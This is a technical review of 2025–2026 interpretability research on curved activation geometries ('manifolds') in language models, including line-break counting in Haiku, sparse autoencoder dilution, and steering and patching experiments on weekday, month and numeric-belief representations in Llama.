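A single boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the sum differs between these distances. Near the end of the model, the characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, that boundary distinguished line breaks from non-breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

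Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by altering the model's activations. When they deleted the main directions of the count curve from an early layer, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a newline. They then took a line of 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

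They also used the mechanism to build a kind of visual illusion. In listings of code changes, the string "@@" marks a place where counting may have to restart, and some counting heads attend to it. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, without changing the line's length, disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

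This is much better evidence that the model uses the curve than there was for the weekday circle, because it includes the weights that rotate one curve against another. But it provides little evidence about the points between the observed values, because the patched activations were averages for whole-number counts, and a line always has a whole number of characters.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in models with public weights, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models of all sizes predicted only 12% to 20% of the line breaks correctly. Pythia-410m, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2, predicted 64% correctly, and Gemma 2 models 71% to 78%, so training data probably matters more here than size. The better models generally had smooth, ordered curves, but the first three principal components already covered 94% to 98%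 of the variance, and the count was easiest to read in layers 3 to 18 rather than at the start.

T-Tech describes its probes as correlational, and it did not repeat the interventions or the work on boundary heads. In the first two components, the curves made about one turn over the full 150 characters. PCA can bend any smoothly ordered series into an arch, so the plots alone are weak evidence. The open models reproduce the skill and the general shape, but T-Tech did not test whether they use the shape as Haiku does.

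### How dictionaries break up a curve

Haiku's ten counting features divide their curve neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked whether SAEs usually capture curves this well. An SAE could use a small fixed set of directions that together span the space containing a curve, with the same directions active at every point. It could also "shatter" the curve, so that each direction covers a separate stretch. They call the intermediate case dilution, where many partly redundant directions overlap and no small group accounts for the curve.

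They trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many directions it took to rebuild curves for concepts such as years, colours and temperature. They found dilution, since the number was well above the dimension of the space containing each curve. For years, some directions responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

Someone who reads the directions one at a time can therefore miss what they have in common. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of Bhalla's co-authors work, describes a curve that arranges words by how nearly they rhyme with "-ore". The labels for its SAE directions include words beginning with "Hor", the prefix "Port" and the word "correlation", but none is about rhyme.

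This also affects the search for new shapes. Engels and colleagues had grouped directions that point almost the same way. Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed to separate the directions for days, colours and temperature, and that grouping directions by whether they are active together or exclude each other worked much better. With their method, they also found a curve nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They still regard the method as a stopgap until someone builds a dictionary that learns whole shapes.

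### What interpretability took from neuroscience

Researchers borrowed comparisons, names and measures from neuroscience, but it contributed little to the discoveries. The number helix came out of work on small addition networks, and Gurnee and colleagues started from dictionary features.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) had proposed borrowing population geometry and many other methods from brain research. They suggested that interpretability may benefit from more hypothesis-driven techniques, which search for the dimensions tied to a variable chosen in advance. They also warned that geometry alone cannot support causal claims. Wes Gurnee was a co-author, and a year later the line-break study he wrote with colleagues compared its counting features to place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot. It compared the features for characters remaining to boundary cells, which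 fire at a particular distance from a wall. The counting features also cover wider ranges at higher counts, much as brains represent larger numbers less precisely. Gurnee and colleagues call these analogies suggestive and imperfect. They drew the analogies after finding the features, so neuroscience helped them describe the result but not reach it. Bhalla and colleagues borrowed more directly, plotting tuning curves for SAE directions as a neuroscientist would for cells.

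The term "neural manifold" was also passing from neuroscience into research on artificial networks. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper that others were already citing in 2025, uses it in the title of a study of artificial networks. Other papers write "feature manifold", "representation manifold" or "concept manifold", sometimes for the same object. Bhalla and colleagues admit that their use of "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has established that real activations meet the mathematical definition.

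The clearest case of a tool borrowed from neuroscience is manifold capacity, which measures how easily a flat boundary separates clouds of activity. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chung, Polo and Chung, 2026) applied it to models that write out their reasoning. SueYeon Chung, a theoretical neuroscientist, had helped develop the measure and had co-written the review that defined object manifolds. The main task was to evaluate nested true-or-false expressions with 31 steps. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning got 99.2% of the final answers right when it wrote out the steps and 59% when it had to answer at once.

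At each stage of the written reasoning, Chun and colleagues grouped the activations by whether a given step was true or false. The capacity for that step rose sharply just before the model wrote its result, then fell, and rose again by less when a later step needed the result. The accuracy of a trained linear readout did not show this pulse, because it stayed high long after the step was over. Chun and colleagues suggest that the model makes a result easily separable only while it is needed, which frees room for other results. That fits the data, but capacity measures separability, and a pulse alone does not prove that the model depends on that separability. The manifolds here are also clouds of activations for two answers rather than a curve for a continuous quantity, so language-model research took on both of the meanings that "manifold" has in neuroscience.

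Two parts of the neuroscientific idea did not carry over. In a brain, activity moves along the manifold over time, and each state helps to produce the next. A feature manifold is usually a collection of activations from separate inputs. As a model reads a line, the count does advance along its curve from token to token, but the model computes each token's position afresh from the earlier text instead of updating a single state. Chun and colleagues do track changes over time, but they measure separability at successive points and give no rule for how one state leads to another.

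The borrowed idea also leaves out the limits that wiring sets on activity. Sadtler and colleagues' monkeys struggled to produce activity outside the usual patterns, and in attractor models the connections pull activity back to the surface. A researcher can write any vector into a language model's activations, and the idea of a feature manifold doesn't imply that the next layer will pull it back. The ripples in Haiku's curve do reflect a shortage of dimensions, which explains why training might favour the shape but doesn't make other states impossible.

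### The case for single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire questioned whether researchers need to look past individual neurons, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had seemed interpretable. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% were interpretable. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if we treat positive and negative activations separately.

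*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, offers some support. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to predict almost as well as before. Larger models needed a smaller share, down from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so even if each neuron is easy to describe, there are many to combine.

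Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether to study single cells or populations. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question on language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They randomly rotated the activations of 12 models, which changes what each axis measures but preserves every distance, and therefore the shape of every manifold. After rotation, the average match between the axes of different models fell slightly but consistently, from 0.27 to 0.25, and matches with human brain responses fell by 17% and 27% in two experiments. The rotation would have made no difference if single axes meant nothing, so a purely geometric description misses something. Single axes are also an incomplete description, because the original axes fell well short of the best possible match.

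Cammarata's argument challenges SAEs more than it challenges manifolds. Each head-direction cell fires mainly when the animal faces one direction, yet the population's activity still traces a ring. The argument also concerns neurons inside the MLPs, whereas Haiku's counting curve lies in the activations that pass between layers. Attention heads contributed about four times as much to that curve as the MLPs did, so a list of well-described neurons would leave out most of how it is made.

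## Do models use these shapes? The tests of 2026

Gurnee and colleagues had traced Haiku's counting curve to the line breaks it affects. At the start of 2026, no one had done the same for the better-known weekday circle. Three studies that year examined the circle in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The teams intervened at different places in the network, which explains why their results seem to conflict.

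### Steering along the weekday curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared the shape of Llama's activations with the shape of its outputs. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the layer 28 activation at the last token before the answer. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave seven points, one for each day, and fitted a smooth closed curve through them.

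They did the same for the outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day of the week and one for everything else. The distance between two lists p and q was (1/√2)·‖√p − √q‖, which is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when no answer has a nonzero probability in both. The outputs also formed a loop in calendar order, because when Llama gives Friday the highest probability, it gives more of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday than to more distant days.

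Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. The weekday figure mainly shows that both loops have the days in the same order with similar spacing. If seven points are evenly spaced in the same order around each of two loops, the distances along the loops correlate perfectly, even if the loops have nothing else in common.

In the steering tests, Wurgaft's team moved the activation between every pair of days in small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On a straight path it jumped between distant days, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single day. As in Sadtler and colleagues' cursor experiment, staying within the usual patterns of activity gave better control.

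The table also covers questions about letters ("What letter comes four letters after M?") and people's ages, which form open curves. The last two columns give the average distance between the steered outputs and the curve of normal outputs, where lower is better.

| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Same, in a straight line | Deviation when steering along the curve | Same, in a straight line |
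|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The researchers also ran the test backwards. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search could leave the activation curve, but its solutions for weekdays followed the curve fairly well (R² = 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line). The match was weaker for ages (R² = 0.47, against 0.24 for a straight line).

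Another experiment used a shape that Llama could not have learned from its training text. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the places on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model the sequence of words from a long random walk between neighbouring places. The activations came to form a curved sheet, and steering along one of its axes changed the predicted position along that axis but barely changed it along the other.

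These experiments show that the curve at layer 28 controls the answer, but not how the model reached it, since the model has done most of the computation by that layer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they manipulated outputs directly and left the study of a calculation's intermediate steps to future work.

### Six months after August

In the same month, an overlapping team studied those intermediate steps in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). They asked how Llama works out which month is six months after August. Small networks trained only on modular addition add by rotation, so one might expect Llama to start at August and move six places around its circle of months.

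If Llama used a circle of months to find the answer, crossing from December into January should be no harder than any other step. But Llama answered every question correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, and only about two thirds correctly when it fell in the next year, for intervals of up to 12 months. This is only a hint, because the wording of the questions affects accuracy. The slightly older Llama 3 8B was almost perfect on Engels and colleagues' version of the task.

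Feucht's team looked for where the model combines the month with the interval by searching for small sets of directions that they could patch separately. For example, they could take "two months after April" and replace only the part that encodes the month with the matching part from a question about October. The answer should then be December. At the final token, just before the MLP in layer 18, such patches worked 93% to 99% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, they mostly failed, but patching the answer worked. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. For ordinary sums, the answer appeared at the same place.

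The researchers then took the part of the activation that encodes the answer to "six months after August" and patched it into an unrelated sum. Llama answered 14, because August is the eighth month and 6 + 8 = 14. If the model had already worked out the month, one might have expected 2 or "February". Across all the month questions, the patched sum gave the expected total more than 60% of the time and never gave a month. Questions with the same month as their answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers.

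Patching also worked in the other direction. Patching the answer to "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model say February. When Llama got a month question wrong, it had often done the addition correctly. For "twenty months after October", it could reach 30 but fail to convert that into June.

The 60% includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. This error makes sense if the model uses the number features that Kantamneni and Tegmark had described. Feucht and colleagues found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, each of which has the same value at 14 as at 114. They found no sign that the calculation used a period of 12 for months or 7 for days.

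In the layer-18 MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of them, perform most of that layer's part of the addition. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the MLP left it at 86%. The neurons that matter for months and weekdays are all among these 28. They form clusters, each of which computes the total for one period. For example, two neurons track whether the total is odd or even, and without them the model gives more probability to the months on either side of the right one. These neurons perform part of the calculation that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate.

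Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circle itself and found it consistently across the layers at the token that names the month or day. At the final token, where the addition takes place, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although patching had shown that the answer was present several layers earlier.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that moving a point on the input circle changes the answer, because the circle at the input token encodes which month or day the question is about. If we move the point from August to September, the later layers read a 9 instead of an 8, the total becomes 15, and the answer changes to March. The intervention should stop working once the model has copied the month to the final token. In Llama 3.1 the copying happens around layer 17, close to where Engels and colleagues saw the effect fade. So the model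 reads its input from the circle but does not add by moving around it. Wurgaft and colleagues steered a different circle, which forms at the final token after the addition.

The account fits weekdays least well, which have no standard numbering. Patching suggested that Llama treats Monday as 5, but steering with the number features worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand this mismatch. Steering also required ten times the features' normal strength and failed on some prompts. They studied only one model and did not work out how it converts 14 to February, a step that might still use a circle of twelve months.

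### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

Calendar arithmetic needs only whole days, so a model could do it even if the points between days on the weekday circle meant nothing. Engels and colleagues had made a first attempt to test whether those points have meaning. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer-30 activations in the plane of the circle. The early version lay closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday, as expected if the circle represented continuous time. However, they did not intervene on the activations to test whether the model used this shift.

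They had also moved activations to points across the disc at layer 5 and found that the angle determined the answer. But they recorded only the highest-scoring day, which changes in steps even if the representation is continuous.

In *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim directly tested the points between the days. They fitted a curve through the seven days as Wurgaft's team had, but mostly used ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They then moved the activation at the weekday token around the curve in equal steps.

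When they did this at layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, it changed much more smoothly. The same difference appeared with Wurgaft and colleagues' own arithmetic questions, so the choice of sentences does not explain it. Few layers remain after layer 28, so a mixture of two days there passes almost directly into a mixture of two answers. After a change at layer 2, the later layers can push the activation towards one day or the other. Smooth steering near the output is therefore poor evidence that the model represents anything between the days.

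Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. Earlier work had found that activations from real inputs tend to lie in regions where small changes matter little. The seven days lay in such regions, which extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. For movements along the curve, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between the days as at them, Mistral 7B 6.7 times and GPT-2 XL only 1.3 times. For movements in all directions combined, the ratios were much smaller: 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. Part of the pattern came from the model's scores for the weekday names, but a weaker pattern remained when the researchers excluded those names from the output.

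If the points between days mean something, they most obviously represent times of day. Each day takes up about 51° of the circle, so its hours should spread over roughly that range. Gupta and colleagues used sentences that gave a clock time and a day, and found shifts of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. The shifts went in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

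The model represents the time of day, but almost entirely at right angles to the plane of the circle. To test what the model uses, the researchers took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the predicted hour. Moving the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along the direction that separates "late" from "early" made the predicted hour 1.1 hours later, and the reverse push made it 1.8 hours earlier. These larger changes show that the prompts and the measurement could detect an effect, which makes the near-zero result for days the strongest evidence against the continuous-time reading.

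The points in between might instead represent uncertainty about the day. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation mostly stayed in the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. At equal odds, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. That fits Olah's description of a feature as a family of rays, with certainty as the feature's strength. For neighbouring days, though, the two groups of activations were too close to separate cleanly.

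Finally, the researchers used 32,799 web excerpts that ended in a weekday to look for anything else that might fill the gaps. At first the activations for different days overlapped heavily. To see why, they put each of the seven days at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This removes any shift that the context gives to all seven days alike, but not a rotation around the circle. The activations then fell into seven clusters, and their scatter dropped from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, so context mostly shifts the whole circle without rotating it.

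These results favour seven separate states over one continuous variable, and they fit Prieto and colleagues' finding that separate one-dimensional features can arrange themselves in a circle. The circle is still real, since the days lie in calendar order. Gupta and colleagues point out that they studied only one concept, and that it may be unusually likely to show gaps because its values are discrete. They are also unsure whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations that real inputs produce. Josh Engels and Eric Michaud, who found the weekday circle, commented on a draft, as did Thomas Fel, a co-author of the steering study. No published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

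Even the loop of outputs has gaps. Goodfire, which did much of the steering work, describes them as seven clusters in a rough circle, with a path fitted through the clusters.

### A quantity without gaps

A better test would use a quantity that can take any value. In February 2026, before any of the three weekday studies, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (*The Shape of Beliefs*) studied such a quantity in Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller relative of the model in those studies. They gave this smaller model long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn at random from a bell curve with a chosen mean and spread (standard deviation). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that bell curve.

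The model had therefore estimated both the mean and the spread, and the activations varied smoothly with each. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the spread at 100, the activations traced a curve. Varying the spread from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500 produced a second curve, roughly at right angles to the first. The activations for different combinations of mean and spread form a curved surface, which adding the two curves does not reproduce.

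Sarfati and colleagues then tried to raise the mean without changing the spread. They took activations from lists with a mean of 300 and moved them towards those for a mean of 700. When they moved the activations in a straight line, the model's predictions were far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. The spread stayed close to 100 when they followed the curve instead. Here the points in between have a clear meaning, because a list can have any mean from 300 to 700, and steering to one of these points gives roughly the predictions that a list with that mean would produce.

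The model does not follow this curve when it changes its own estimate. In another experiment, the mean of the list jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's estimate of the mean adapted quickly, but its predictions first became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Steering along the curve thus controls one property of the output but skips the period of uncertainty that new evidence normally causes.

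Sarfati and colleagues worked only with numbers, and they note that continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language. They also steered in the last layer, where even the weekday curve would probably look smooth. Repeating the experiment in an early layer would show whether the rest of the network preserves intermediate values or moves them towards a few particular ones, as it does with the days.
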